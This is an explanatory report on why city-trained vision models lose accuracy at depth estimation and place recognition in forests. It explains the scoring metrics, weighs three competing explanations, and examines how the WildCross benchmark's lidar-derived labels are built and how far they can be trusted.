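# How vision models trained mainly on city images fail in forests and other natural environments

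## The models, the two tasks and how they are scored

A robot driving along a forest trail has to work out from its camera images how far away the next tree trunk is and whether it has been at this spot before. The first task is depth estimation. The second is visual place recognition, which means finding, among stored images, one from the same place as the current image. Robots for farming, environmental monitoring and search and rescue depend on both, and engineers increasingly use large neural networks trained on millions of images for these tasks. Many of these networks, or the parts added to them for the two tasks, were trained mostly on images of streets and buildings, and their scores drop sharply in forests. *WildCross* (Knights, Reid and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs camera images with laser scans of two Australian forests, measures the drop on both tasks.

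### Pretrained models and the parts added to them

A vision foundation model is a large image model pretrained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. The most important in this report are DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn from images without human labels. The pretrained part, or backbone, cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into features, a list of numbers that encodes what the patch looks like and how it relates to the rest of the image. A task-specific part then converts the features into the output the robot needs, which is a distance at every pixel for depth estimation and one compact summary of the whole image for place recognition.

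Developers of current depth models start from a pretrained backbone and train it further on images with known depth, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven recent depth models, ten of which use DINOv2 or DINOv3 as the backbone. Place recognition methods also build on pretrained backbones, and *Beyond Appearance* (Matheson, McShanag and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods differ mainly in how they combine and adapt the backbone's features. A weakness in the forest can therefore come from the backbone, from the part added to it, or from both.

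Researchers test such a model in two ways. In a zero-shot test, they run the released model on a dataset it never trained on. In a fine-tuned test, they continue its training on data from the target setting, then score it on images they held back. The kind of scene in a zero-shot test can still be familiar. For example, a model trained on images of twenty cities can be tested zero-shot on a twenty-first.

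A forest is harder for these models than another city because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The problem predates foundation models. Liu and colleagues recall that early depth networks trained on indoor scenes failed on driving scenes, and the reverse, because the two differ in the size of the scene and in the camera. Knights and colleagues report zero-shot and fine-tuned scores side by side to show how far a model trained mainly on cities falls short of the same model after forest training. This comparison does not isolate the cause of the gap, because forest training data introduce new scenery, a new camera and a new range of distances all at once.

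The reference distances come from lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An echo from a trunk 15 m away returns after about 100 billionths of a second. Many pulses produce a cloud of 3D points, which researchers can project into a camera image to give many of its pixels a measured depth.

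### Why one image leaves distance open

A camera offers no such measurement. In the simplest camera model, which Gammelli and colleagues derive from straight rays through a pinhole, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z lands on the image at

x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z,

where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves x and y unchanged. A trunk 0.3 m wide at 5 m and a trunk 0.6 m wide at 10 m both appear with a width of 0.06f, and nothing in the geometry of the picture separates them. Jiang and colleagues give the starkest case, a photograph of a blank wall, which could show a wall 1 m away or 5 m away.

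Focal length adds a second ambiguity. If the 0.3 m trunk is moved back to 10 m and photographed with twice the focal length, its width in the image is again 0.06f. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by rendering one indoor room with several virtual cameras. Two cameras with different fields of view, placed at different distances, produced similar images even though the depths differed. When cameras with different optics were placed at the same position, the depths were the same but the images looked very different. Some depth models therefore take the focal length as an input, and others estimate it from the image.

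The first ambiguity remains even when the focal length is known, so a model has to rely on regularities in its training data, such as the usual size of familiar objects. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Dijk and de Croon, who altered images to see which cues one depth network used. They found that it relied mainly on an object's vertical position in the image and less on its apparent size. The pinhole equation shows that this cue works on level ground, such as a flat road. If the camera points horizontally from height h and the foot of an object appears a distance y below the image centre, the object's distance is Z = fh / y. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1 m above the ground, a trunk whose foot appears 100 pixels below the centre is 10 m away. If the ground under that trunk rises by half a metre, as it might on a bumpy trail, its foot appears only 50 pixels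 below the centre, and the same rule gives 20 m, double the true distance.

This is why researchers distinguish two versions of the task, relative depth and metric depth. A relative depth map shows which pixels are nearer or farther, without units. Multiplying a correct relative depth map by any positive number gives an equally correct map, and for some models, so does adding the same constant to every pixel. Metric depth is an estimate of each pixel's distance in metres, which a robot needs if it has to brake.

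### Scoring a depth map

Three scores recur throughout the literature. Write p for the predicted depth at a pixel and g for the true depth, and take the averages over the n pixels that have a measured depth:

- δ1 = the share of pixels for which the larger of p/g and g/p is below 1.25
- AbsRel = (1/n) Σ |p − g| / g
- RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (p − g)² ]

A higher δ1 is better, as is a lower AbsRel (the average error as a fraction of the true depth) or RMSE (in metres). Knights and colleagues describe δ1 as the share of pixels that are off by no more than 25%, but the ratio test is slightly stricter than that for underestimates. At a true depth of 10 m, it accepts predictions between 8 and 12.5 m, so a prediction of 7.5 m fails even though it is off by only 25%.

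Suppose an image has three measured pixels, with true depths of 4, 10 and 20 m, and two models predict them.

| Predicted depths (m) | δ1 | AbsRel | RMSE | After the best single rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 15, 30 | 0 | 0.5 | about 6.6 m | no error left |
| 4, 4, 20 | 2/3 | 0.2 | about 3.5 m | almost the same error |

The first model places everything 1.5 times too far away. Each ratio is 1.5, so no pixel passes the δ1 test, and dividing the map by 1.5 removes the whole error. This is a scale error, one that multiplying the whole depth map by one number would remove. The second model gets the near and far points exactly right and places the middle one at 4 m instead of 10. No factor repairs that. To bring the middle point within tolerance the map would have to grow more than twofold, which would ruin the other two points, and even the factor that minimises RMSE, about 1.06, lowers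 it only from 3.46 to 3.40 m. What remains after the best single rescaling is a shape error. (Jiang and colleagues call it an error of structure.)

The second model does better on all three scores, but the first is easier to fix. Jiang and colleagues point out that when the shape is right, one known length in the scene is in principle enough to correct every depth. Without that correction, the first model is more dangerous for a robot heading towards the nearest trunk, because it estimates 6 m of free trail where there are only 4 m.

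The scores also respond differently to the same error. If a map's only error is its scale, δ1 is either 1 or 0. A map that places every point 24% too far away scores 1, and one that places every point 26% too far away scores 0. A modest scale error can therefore cause a large drop in δ1, and AbsRel is the better guide to the size of the error. RMSE gives more weight to distant points. In the first prediction, every point has the same relative error, but the point at 20 m contributes more than three quarters of the squared error.

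To separate the two kinds of error, Jiang and colleagues compute the median of g/p for each image, multiply the prediction by it and score the result again. This factor is 2/3 for the first prediction, so scaling removes the error, but it is 1 for the second, so the score doesn't change. They also track how much the factor varies between images. If a model overestimates every image by the same factor of 1.5, an engineer can measure that factor once and divide all later predictions by it. But if the factor varies between 0.7 and 1.5, the robot needs a new measurement to correct each image.

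An average over many images can also hide failures on individual ones. Jiang and colleagues count an image as a failure when its δ1 is below 0.5. MoGe-3, one of the models they tested, had almost the same mean δ1 on two datasets, 0.926 and 0.927, but it failed on 0.3% of the images in one and 5.5% in the other. That difference is large for a robot, which uses depth one image at a time.

### Place recognition as a search

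Place recognition needs no distances. Schubert, Neubert and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Place Recognition*, a tutorial, describe the standard procedure. A network turns each stored image into a descriptor, a list of perhaps 128 or 4,096 numbers that summarises the image so that it can be compared with others. The robot's current image, the query, gets a descriptor of the same length. The system then compares the query with every stored descriptor, usually by cosine similarity:

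s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A good network gives images of one place similar descriptors and images of different places dissimilar ones.

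The stored image with the highest similarity is the top match. The system can accept it outright, or only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It can also check the geometry of the best few candidates by testing whether small details in the query and each candidate line up in a way that a real camera movement could produce. The same search works across sensors, as in cross-modal place recognition, where the query descriptor comes from a camera image and the stored descriptors come from lidar scans.

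### Loop closure and the cost of a false match

Robots use place recognition mainly to correct their maps. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while locating itself in it. It estimates its path by adding up many small movements, and the small errors in each accumulate into drift. After a kilometre of trail, the robot may return to its starting point while its map shows the start and end of the path several metres apart. If it recognises the place, it can add a loop closure, a constraint that ties its current position to the earlier one. An optimiser then adjusts the whole path to fit all the constraints as well as possible, which spreads the accumulated error along the loop.

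A false match feeds the same machinery a falsehood. Most optimisers minimise the sum of squared disagreements, so one constraint that is badly wrong can outweigh a great many that are nearly right. Consider a robot that travels 100 m in a straight line and measures each metre correctly, and then wrongly matches the end of the trail to its beginning. If the optimiser gives the false closure the same weight as each one-metre measurement, it looks for the step length d that minimises

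100(d − 1)² + (100d)².

The answer is d = 1/101, so the optimiser shrinks every metre to about a centimetre, and 100 m of trail to just under one metre. Real systems weight their measurements differently, but the same mechanism is behind the warning in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook that a false closure can severely distort the map.

Researchers disagree about how much false closures still matter. Schubert and colleagues argue that they are less of a worry now that robust optimisation limits the pull of any constraint that clashes with the rest, and that finding enough true closures now matters more. The later *TACO* (2026), which proposes its own robust optimiser, notes that even one false closure can invalidate the estimated path, and reports that most SLAM systems still set conservative thresholds to keep false matches out. *Improving Map Consistency in Graph-Based LiDAR SLAM* (2026)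 points out that this caution makes systems miss true closures. Because working systems still use thresholds to reject false matches, a place recognition method has to be judged on how well its similarity scores separate right matches from wrong ones, as well as on how often its top match is right.

### Two scores for place recognition

Recall@1 measures how often the top match is right. *Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (2026), a benchmark of seabed images, gives the general formula. With one candidate per query it becomes:

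Recall@1 = (queries whose top match is correct) / (queries that have a correct match in the database).

In other fields, recall means the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Here, a query with five correct images in the database counts as a full success if the top-ranked result is one of them. The denominator excludes queries from places the robot has never visited, so, as Schubert and colleagues note, the score does not measure whether a system can tell that a place is new. A robot on its first trip through a forest has to make that judgment constantly.

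Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct. If every query has a correct match and the robot accepts every top match, its precision equals Recall@1, so a Recall@1 of 90% means that one accepted loop closure in ten is false. To avoid this, the robot accepts only matches above a similarity threshold. Recall at 100% precision is the share of queries it can accept when the threshold is strict enough to exclude every false match.

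Suppose four queries, all with a correct match in the database, have top matches with similarities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and only the third match is wrong. Recall@1 is 75%. To exclude the wrong match, the threshold must be above 0.85, which leaves only the first two matches, so recall at 100% precision is 50%. If the wrong match had a similarity of 0.95 instead, Recall@1 would still be 75%, but any threshold that accepted a match would also accept the wrong one. Recall at 100% precision would then, strictly, be undefined. Schubert and colleagues mention that some researchers use recall at 99% or 95% precision instead.

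The two scores can also differ widely on real data. Matheson and colleagues tried two ways of adding information from preceding images to the search, on a forest route that the robot repeated in the same direction. Recall@1 was 94.1% for one and 91.5% for the other, but recall at 100% precision was 71.6% and 36.5%. A single confident mistake can sharply lower the second score, but loop closure is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake. *Visual Loop Closure Detection Through Deep Graph Consensus* (2025) found low recall at 100% precision for the place recognition methods it tested, and concluded that their matches need a geometric check before they can be used in a map.

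### Lookalike places and opposite directions

Confident mistakes often come from perceptual aliasing, where different places look alike. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) lists repeating corridors, symmetrical buildings and similar foliage as typical causes. A street usually has a shopfront or sign that distinguishes one corner from the next, but a forest trail may have similar trunks and ground for several hundred metres. The opposite problem occurs when light, weather or season changes a place so much that the system no longer recognises it. The robot then misses a loop closure, which lets drift continue but adds no false constraint to the map.

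A reverse revisit is a return to a place while travelling in the opposite direction. A forward-facing camera then captures the far side of every trunk and the stretch of trail that was behind it the first time, so the two images may have little or nothing in common. Whether they show "the same place" depends on the definition. Schubert and colleagues require some shared visible content. Knights and colleagues count a retrieved image as correct if its camera was within 25 m of the query's camera, regardless of which way the cameras faced. For training, they accept only matching pairs taken within 5 m and 15° of each other, because reverse revisits would otherwise supply pairs with almost no overlap. A miss on a reverse revisit can therefore mean that the model overlooked something visible in both images, or that the images shared no visible content.

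## Three explanations for the failures

Low scores in a forest, like missed reverse revisits, can have more than one cause, and the remedy depends on which is at work. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- Training data: the models learned from streets, so they fail among trees, and natural training data would repair them.
- Correctable output: the pretrained features and the relative depth transfer well. What breaks is the metric scale, or the part that developers fitted to city data, so a few measurements or a new task-specific part would be enough.
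- Missing information: forests repeat themselves, offer few cues to depth and look different from behind, so no amount of similar training fully helps.

This grouping is a reconstruction. The authors make the arguments in separate papers, and several of them make more than one.

### The models learned from streets

Knights and colleagues built WildCross because they saw a shortage of natural data. They point out that recent place recognition methods rely on very large image collections such as GSV-Cities and SF-XL. The depth model they tested had learned metric depth from KITTI, a set of street recordings from a car, and from its computer-generated counterpart, Virtual KITTI. They report that even methods with broad pretraining often perform much worse in forests than in cities, and conclude that the field needs large natural datasets. In a companion paper, *Cross-Modal Benchmarking for Robotic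 Perception in Natural Environments*, Hall, Knights and colleagues (2026) extend the diagnosis to vision foundation models in general, which they describe as largely trained on structured, urban scenes. That description is easier to defend for the parts added for each task than for backbones such as DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of web images.

Training on street images could cause the failures in depth estimation by teaching a model too few cues to distance. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon reviewed the textbook cues and expected only two to apply to the street images in KITTI: an object's vertical position in the image and its apparent size. For example, the resolution is too low for texture to help, and the distances are too short for haze. Training on these images therefore does little to teach a network the other cues,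 even if a forest image contains them.

Place recognition may fail because images of different places get similar descriptors. Keetha, Mishra and colleagues (2023) found in *AnyLoc* that methods trained on city images produce very similar descriptors in unfamiliar surroundings such as caves or the sea floor. If every image of a forest gets nearly the same descriptor, the right match may have a similarity of 0.97 and a wrong one 0.96, and a slight change of light can make the wrong one rank first.

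Methods trained in one city often work well in another, according to *M3GA-Wild* (Griffiths, Haghighat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for matching ground data to aerial data in forests. An unfamiliar location is therefore not enough to cause the failures. The problem also extends beyond cameras, as *TreeLoc++* (2026) reports that lidar place recognition models trained on city scans generalise poorly to forests. It also reports a gap between one forest and another, which complicates the proposed remedy of training on natural data, because that data may have to come from much the same kind of forest.

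If training data alone explains the failures, a model trained on enough images of natural environments should do about as well in a forest as current models do in a city.

### The output is wrong in a way that is easy to correct

Marsal, Chapoutot and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Monocular Metric Depth Estimation*, make this case for depth. Models such as Depth Anything avoid the ambiguity of scale by predicting only relative depth, and their large and varied training sets let those predictions carry over to new scenes. The model outputs a number d at each pixel, larger for nearer points, and the method assumes that the true distance D satisfies

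1/D = αd + β,

where the scaling factor α and the offset β are the same for every pixel of the image.

Two measured points are enough to find α and β. Suppose the model gives d = 0.9 for a trunk at 2 m and d = 0.1 for a trunk at 10 m. Then 0.5 = 0.9α + β and 0.1 = 0.1α + β, so α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. A third trunk with d = 0.3 has 1/D = 0.2, which puts it at 5 m. Real measurements contain errors, so the method uses more points, from a low-resolution lidar or from the camera's movement. It then uses RANSAC, a procedure that fits α and β to small random subsets of the points and keeps the fit that matches the most points. The robot has to repeat this for every image, because the model may not normalise two images in the same way. The method needs no new dataset, and the model keeps the generality it might lose through fine-tuning. The tests covered indoor, driving and general outdoor benchmarks,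 none of them dedicated to forests.

This correction can remove more than a scale error. Without the offset β, the example would give 1/D = 0.45 and 0.05, or distances of about 2.2 and 20 m instead of 2 and 10 m. Multiplying by a single factor can't correct both distances, so this counts as a shape error, but adding β removes it. Researchers who fit an offset will therefore usually find less remaining error than those who fit only a factor.

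*An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigation system built on this premise. Depth Anything V2 estimates relative depth with no further training, and a SLAM system that combines a camera with a motion sensor provides the sparse points. In the real-world trials on off-road terrain with obstacles, the robot reached its goal in every run, as it did with lidar.

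Place recognition has no scale to correct, so for this task the explanation concerns the part of the model that turns features into a descriptor. Keetha and colleagues call general-purpose features "the right substrate" for recognising places anywhere. Their method, AnyLoc, keeps the backbone and replaces the city-trained part with a step that needs no training. This step groups the features of many images into clusters, then records how an image's features deviate from each cluster's centre. Adapting it to a new kind of environment only requires computing new centres. AnyLoc achieved up to four times the Recall@1 of earlier methods across tests that included underground, underwater and aerial images, but no forest. When Matheson and colleagues tried it on WildCross, it did worst of three descriptors, so its success elsewhere is weak support for the explanation in forests. Treating AnyLoc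 and depth rescaling as one explanation is also part of the reconstruction, since each paper deals with only one of the two tasks.

The depth argument also has a weak point, because the formula needs the same α and β everywhere in the image. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Any to Full*, report that relative depth often has distortions that call for different factors in different parts of the image. According to *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026), the assumption often fails in scenes with diverse objects, varied depths or complex layouts, and a forest trail fits that description. Both papers still use sparse measurements. Zhou and colleagues feed them into the depth model itself, so that its prediction becomes consistent enough for a single fit. A weaker version of the explanation therefore still holds, in which sparse measurements are enough if they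 are used for more than fitting two numbers per image.

### The image does not contain the answer

Hall and colleagues end their depth results with a different diagnosis from the one they began with, attributing the difficulty to large differences in depth between trees and very few visual cues to indicate them. *DepthCues* (2024) tests how well vision models use six such cues: elevation (vertical position), light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. Several of these could fail on a trail. Undergrowth can cover the foot of a trunk, which removes the elevation cue, and a winding path has no long parallel edges to converge in perspective. Occlusion shows which trunk is in front but not how far apart the trunks are.

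Apparent size is also an unreliable cue to distance when trunks vary in thickness. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a trunk 40 pixels wide is 5 m away if it is 0.2 m thick and 15 m away if it is 0.6 m thick. To pass the δ1 test, a prediction must be below 6.25 m for the thin trunk and above 12 m for the thick one, so no single prediction can pass for both. If both kinds are equally common and nothing else in the image distinguishes them, even a perfectly trained model can get only half of these trunks right. Measuring the distance to that particular trunk would resolve the ambiguity, but measurements elsewhere in the image might not.

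In place recognition, Matheson and colleagues named perceptual aliasing (different places looking alike) and viewpoint change as the main causes of failure in forests, and tested whether other information could compensate. Adding preceding images helped on most routes, but images facing opposite ways often had too little in common for this to work well. Matching the layout of tree trunks, which ignores appearance, performed poorly even when lidar measured the distances. The method missed or merged some trunks and assumed a level camera, so its poor results do not prove that trunk layouts repeat.

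Matching ground images to aerial images is an extreme case, because the canopy hides most of what a camera on the trail can see. Griffiths and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely helped, and concluded that the main problem was a lack of visual correspondence, not overfitting to a particular dataset. They also restricted the search to the area around the query, which removes distant lookalikes and so separates the effect of repetition from that of viewpoint. Limiting the search to 50 m removed about two thirds of the errors for lidar, but with images alone, at most a third of the top matches were correct. That is no better than chance if the search area is a circle around the true position, because matches within 30 m count as correct, and a circle of that radius covers 36% of the search area.

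However, a low score alone does not show that information is missing from the image. *Geometry-Conditioned Visual Place Recognition in Natural Environments* (Nedov, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) estimated depth from each WildCross image and used it to adjust that image's descriptor. Recall@1 for matching images across traversals rose by about five percentage points, with the largest gains on queries from reverse walks and from walks 14 months later. A depth map computed from an image cannot add information about the place that the image lacked, so the original descriptor must have left out usable information. Training data also contributed, since the depth model had learned from forest lidar.

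### How the explanations combine

All three explanations can be true at once. A model may have learned the wrong cues, place everything too far away and receive images that lack the information it needs. This may be why authors combine the explanations. Knights and colleagues blame the shift from city to forest but also single out reverse revisits as a main challenge, and more forest images would not necessarily solve that problem. Matheson and colleagues mention urban training as a reason for poor generalisation before they turn to aliasing and viewpoint.

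In principle, researchers can measure how much each cause contributes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a drop in performance into three parts:

drop = effect of more hard examples + effect of a changed relation between input and answer + effect of examples rare or absent in training.

The three kinds of error have different remedies. Developers can give more weight in training to hard examples they already have, but they have to collect unfamiliar ones. If the relation between the image and the correct output has changed, they may need new labels or additional inputs. Forest scenery is unfamiliar, while a new camera changes the relation because the same pattern of pixels now corresponds to a different distance. Errors from missing information are not counted separately, so an ambiguous trunk could add to any of the three.

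The method is also hard to apply here. It compares the two settings on inputs that occur in both. It finds these inputs by training a classifier to tell the settings apart, then giving more weight to examples the classifier cannot sort with confidence. Forest trails and city streets look so different that there would probably be few such examples, so less direct tests are needed.

### Five questions that separate them

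The authors do not spell out all the predictions below, but they follow from the premises of each explanation.

| Question | Training data | Correctable output | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the training data urban? | Yes, and models with more natural data do better | Yes for the task-specific part, but the backbone's features transfer anyway | It matters little, because broadly trained models fail too |
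| Does rescaling repair depth? | Only partly, because cues learned on streets also distort the shape | Yes, almost entirely | No, gaps between trees stay wrong |
| Does fine-tuning close the gap? | Yes, to about the level of city scores | Yes, but a small correction does nearly as well | Only partly, and least where views share little |
| Does lidar succeed where the camera fails? | Only after training on forest scans | Yes, and a few lidar points also correct the camera's depth | Yes, unless the geometry repeats too |
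| Do the errors stop a robot? | Yes, until its models have natural training data | No, once it rescales its depth | Yes, where cues are missing, even after rescaling and retraining |

None of these questions is decisive alone. Urban training data is compatible with all three explanations, so the main evidence is whether models with different training histories fail differently. Fine-tuning on WildCross uses other walks through the same two forests, recorded with the same camera, so a model that scores well afterwards may still do poorly in a third forest. A poor score may mean only that there was too little training data or that the training method was unsuitable. Griffiths and colleagues' conclusion from failed fine-tuning is better supported than most, because lidar models trained in the same forests did well.

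Unlike a forward-facing camera, a spinning lidar unit measures distance and covers every direction. Its success on reverse revisits could come from the wider view alone. The comparison also has to use lidar models trained in forests, because city-trained ones performed poorly in *TreeLoc++*.

A robot's success is even harder to interpret. A robot may reach its goal despite poor depth estimates if those for the nearest obstacles are roughly right, or fail despite good estimates because its planner finds no path. In the simulated off-road runs of Marsal and colleagues, tall grass stopped many attempts. The software treated grass as an obstacle with either sensor, but the camera version did worse because its depth maps blurred the edges of the grass, creating false obstacles behind it. The points used for rescaling came from the simulator's exact depths, so faulty measurements cannot explain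 the false obstacles. The blurred edges are errors of shape, which rescaling does not correct.

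## How the WildCross forest benchmark is built and how far its labels can be trusted

Most of the evidence on these five questions comes from WildCross, so flaws in its labels or data splits affect the answers. A model may score badly because its estimate of the distance to a tree is wrong or because the reference distance is wrong.

### Eight walks in two forests

The recordings come from Venman National Park and Karawatha Forest Park, two eucalypt forests in Brisbane. Researchers from the robotics group of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made four walks in each forest between June 2021 and August 2022. The eight walks covered 33 km in total and took just under nine hours. The researchers carried the sensors by hand because vehicles and robots could not get through the densest trails.

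The lidar has 16 beams and normally covers 30° vertically. The team mounted it at a 45° tilt on a motor that turns once every two seconds, which widens the vertical coverage to 120° and captures trees from base to crown. The unit also has a motion sensor, a GPS receiver and four cameras, but WildCross uses only the forward-facing camera, which has a horizontal view of about 95°.

| Walk | Date | Route | Venman | Karawatha |
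|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | June 2021 | Reference | 2.64 km, 35,300 images | 5.14 km, 66,100 images |
| 02 | June 2021, same day | Reference in reverse | 2.64 km, 34,100 images | 5.66 km, 75,600 images |
| 03 | December 2021 | Longer alternative route | 4.59 km, 63,800 images | 6.27 km, 114,200 images |
| 04 | August 2022 | Repeat of the reference | 2.81 km, 43,100 images | 3.17 km, 43,800 images |

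Walks are usually labelled with the forest's initial and the walk's number, so V-02 is the reverse walk in Venman. Walks 01 and 02 were recorded almost no time apart, so comparing them shows the effect of direction. Comparing 01 with 04 shows the effect of 14 months with the direction unchanged, although K-04 is too short to repeat all of K-01. The routes also cross themselves, and about a fifth of the images show a place the walker had already passed on the same walk.

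Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the dataset is less varied than a reader might expect from its 476,000 images. The camera took 15 images per second while the walker moved at an average of about 1 m/s, or about 7 cm between images.

Two earlier datasets used the same recordings. *Wild-Places* (Knights, Vidanapathirana and colleagues, 2022) provides the lidar data for place recognition, divided into about 63,000 submaps. Each submap contains the points that the lidar measured within 30 m of the sensor during one second. Because that time is so short, two submaps of the same place from different passes share no measurements. *WildScenes* (Vidanapathirana, Knights and colleagues, 2023) adds images from five of the walks, one for every 5 m walked or 5° turned. Annotators labelled each region of these 9,306 images by hand as one of 15 classes, such as trunk, foliage or mud.

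The WildCross team went back to the raw video of all eight walks and gave each image a camera pose (the camera's position and orientation), a depth map and a map of surface normals (the directions that surfaces face). The poses also link the images to the *Wild-Places* submaps. Knights and colleagues have released the data, code and trained models, so other groups can repeat the tests.

### From laser pulses to depth labels

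A single lidar scan is too sparse to label an image well, so the depth labels come from a map of the whole walk. The mapping software, Wildcat, combines lidar and motion-sensor data to estimate the sensor unit's path, corrects drift when the walker returns to a known place, and merges the scans into one point cloud. According to Vidanapathirana and colleagues, the processing also uses GPS and discards points within 2 m of the sensor, because they may lie on the person carrying it.

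Wildcat's poses and the camera's images have different timestamps. For an image taken at time t, between poses at t₁ and t₂, the position is

x(t) = (1 − u)x₁ + u x₂, with u = (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

If the image was taken a quarter of the way through the interval, its position is a quarter of the way from x₁ to x₂. The pipeline interpolates the orientation similarly, along the shortest rotation between the two poses. The published formula swaps the two orientations, presumably a misprint. A fixed correction from calibration then converts the sensor unit's pose into the camera's.

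The pipeline then projects the map into the image. Knights and colleagues define the depth at a pixel as the distance to the nearest object along the ray through that pixel. Taken literally, this is the length of the ray, whereas Z in the pinhole equations is measured along the camera's axis. At the left and right edges of a 95° view, the ray is nearly 1.5 times as long as Z. Scoring a model against these labels therefore requires checking which distance the files contain.

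Projecting the points directly would also include points the camera cannot see. Points have no size, so those on a nearby trunk rarely block those on a distant tree behind it. The distant points land between the trunk's points in the image and give some of the trunk's pixels the depth of the background.

The pipeline uses surface normals to remove some of these points. It estimates the normal at each point as the direction in which all the points within 0.5 m vary least. On flat ground, the points vary least in height, so the normal is vertical. The pipeline then orients each normal toward where the lidar was when it scanned the point. It discards points whose normals face away from the camera, as well as points behind the camera or outside the image.

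Estimating normals this way works less well on trees, because a neighbourhood with a radius of 0.5 m contains the full thickness of a 0.3 m trunk. If the lidar scanned the trunk from all sides, the points form a tube that is equally thick in every horizontal direction, so there is no unique direction of least variation. A cluster of leaves has no clear surface. The normals that WildCross provides are therefore more reliable for the ground than for vegetation.

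### Removing hidden points

The last filter removes points hidden behind other surfaces. Katz, Tal and Basri introduced the method in *Direct visibility of point sets* (2007), and Katz and Tal, in *On the Visibility of Point Clouds*, later generalised it. With the camera at the origin, WildCross moves each point p along its ray to

F(p) = (p / ‖p‖) · ‖p‖^γ, where γ < 0.

The fraction keeps each point's direction from the camera, and the power replaces its distance. Because γ is negative, the closer a point was to the camera, the farther away it ends up. The method then computes the convex hull of the moved points and the camera. In two dimensions, this hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The method treats points on the hull as visible and points inside it as hidden.

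With γ = −1, a point at 2 m moves to a distance of 1/2 and a point at 10 m moves to 1/10. Suppose the far point lies on a ray between two bark points at 2 m, one 1° to its left and one 1° to its right. The band between the bark points crosses the middle ray at 0.5 × cos 1°, or just under 0.5. The far point, at 0.1, is well inside the band, so the method correctly removes it.

The same exponent fails if the two near points are on separate trunks and the camera can see between them. If each trunk is at an angle θ from the middle ray, the far point reaches the hull only when

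10^γ > 2^γ cos θ, or cos θ < 5^γ.

With γ = −1, cos θ has to be below 0.2, so the opening between the trunks has to be wider than about 157°. At that setting, the method would hide nearly all the background in a forest. An exponent closer to zero allows narrower openings.

| Exponent γ | Narrowest opening at 2 m through which a point at 10 m counts as visible |
|---|---|
| −1 | 157°, or 3.9 m |
| −0.01 | 20.5°, or 0.71 m |
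| −0.001 | 6.5°, or 0.23 m |
| −0.0001 | 2.1°, or 0.07 m |

But if the exponent is too close to zero, the method treats gaps in the measurements as gaps in the scene. If the points on a nearby surface are 10 cm apart, an exponent of −0.0001 leaves the background behind it visible, while −0.001 hides it. No single value is right for both a narrow view between trunks and a sparsely measured bush. Knights and colleagues do not report the value they used. They chose this power function because its result does not depend on the overall size of the scene. Doubling every distance scales all the moved points by the same factor, so the same points stay on the hull.

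Katz and Tal proved that, for points from a continuous surface, the method finds exactly the visible ones as the points become infinitely dense and the parameter approaches its limiting value. They expect errors where a surface is very uneven or nearly parallel to the line of sight, and expect these errors to grow with distance. Foliage is uneven almost everywhere. The method makes errors even on simpler shapes. In *Neural Visibility of Point Sets*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested it on computer models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, with about 2,000 points per object. At the best of three parameter settings, it classified 89.3% of the points correctly.

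### How accurate the labels are

Knights and colleagues show an example in which the filters remove background points from foreground objects. They do not measure the error of the depth labels against an independent instrument, such as a survey scanner, so the labels' accuracy is unknown.

The published accuracy figures are for the map. *Wild-Places* cites a mean error of 0.3 m for Wildcat, which Wildcat's developers measured at other, surveyed sites. Knights and colleagues also aligned the maps of different walks, and in the two examples they show, more than 95% of matched points were within 0.95 m of each other. Errors of this size hardly matter for visual place recognition, where a match within 25 m counts as correct, but they could matter a great deal for depth. If the points from a 0.3 m thick trunk are shifted 0.3 m sideways, they miss the trunk in the image completely, and its pixels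 may get the depth of whatever is behind it. The error between a camera pose and points measured moments earlier is probably much smaller than the error of the whole map, but the map also contains points from other passes along the same trail, which may not line up as well.

Leaves and branches cause errors that better mapping would not remove. A laser pulse may pass between two leaves and hit the trunk behind them, or a branch may move between the scan and the photograph. If a leaf is 3 m away but its pixel is labelled with the depth of a trunk at 6 m, a correct prediction of 3 m fails the δ1 test. The map can also contain one branch in several positions, because it combines measurements from the whole walk.

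*WildScenes* provides the closest thing to a check on the projection. It used the same kind of visibility filter to transfer hand-drawn labels from images to 3D points, and each point received a label from every image in which it counted as visible. With perfect projection and consistent annotators, all the labels of a point would agree. *WildScenes* reports an average agreement of 0.71 across the classes and attributes the disagreement to classes that are hard to tell apart, such as mud and dirt, or trunk and foliage at a distance. But a leaf hidden behind a trunk would also receive a wrong label if the filter treated it as visible, so the figure doesn't separate annotators' inconsistency from projection errors.

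Some pixels have no label. The sky returns no laser pulses, and water returns few reliable ones. Hall and colleagues note that the depth scores include only pixels with a known depth. If no pulse hit a thin branch, a model can miss it without lowering its score, even though a robot could run into it.

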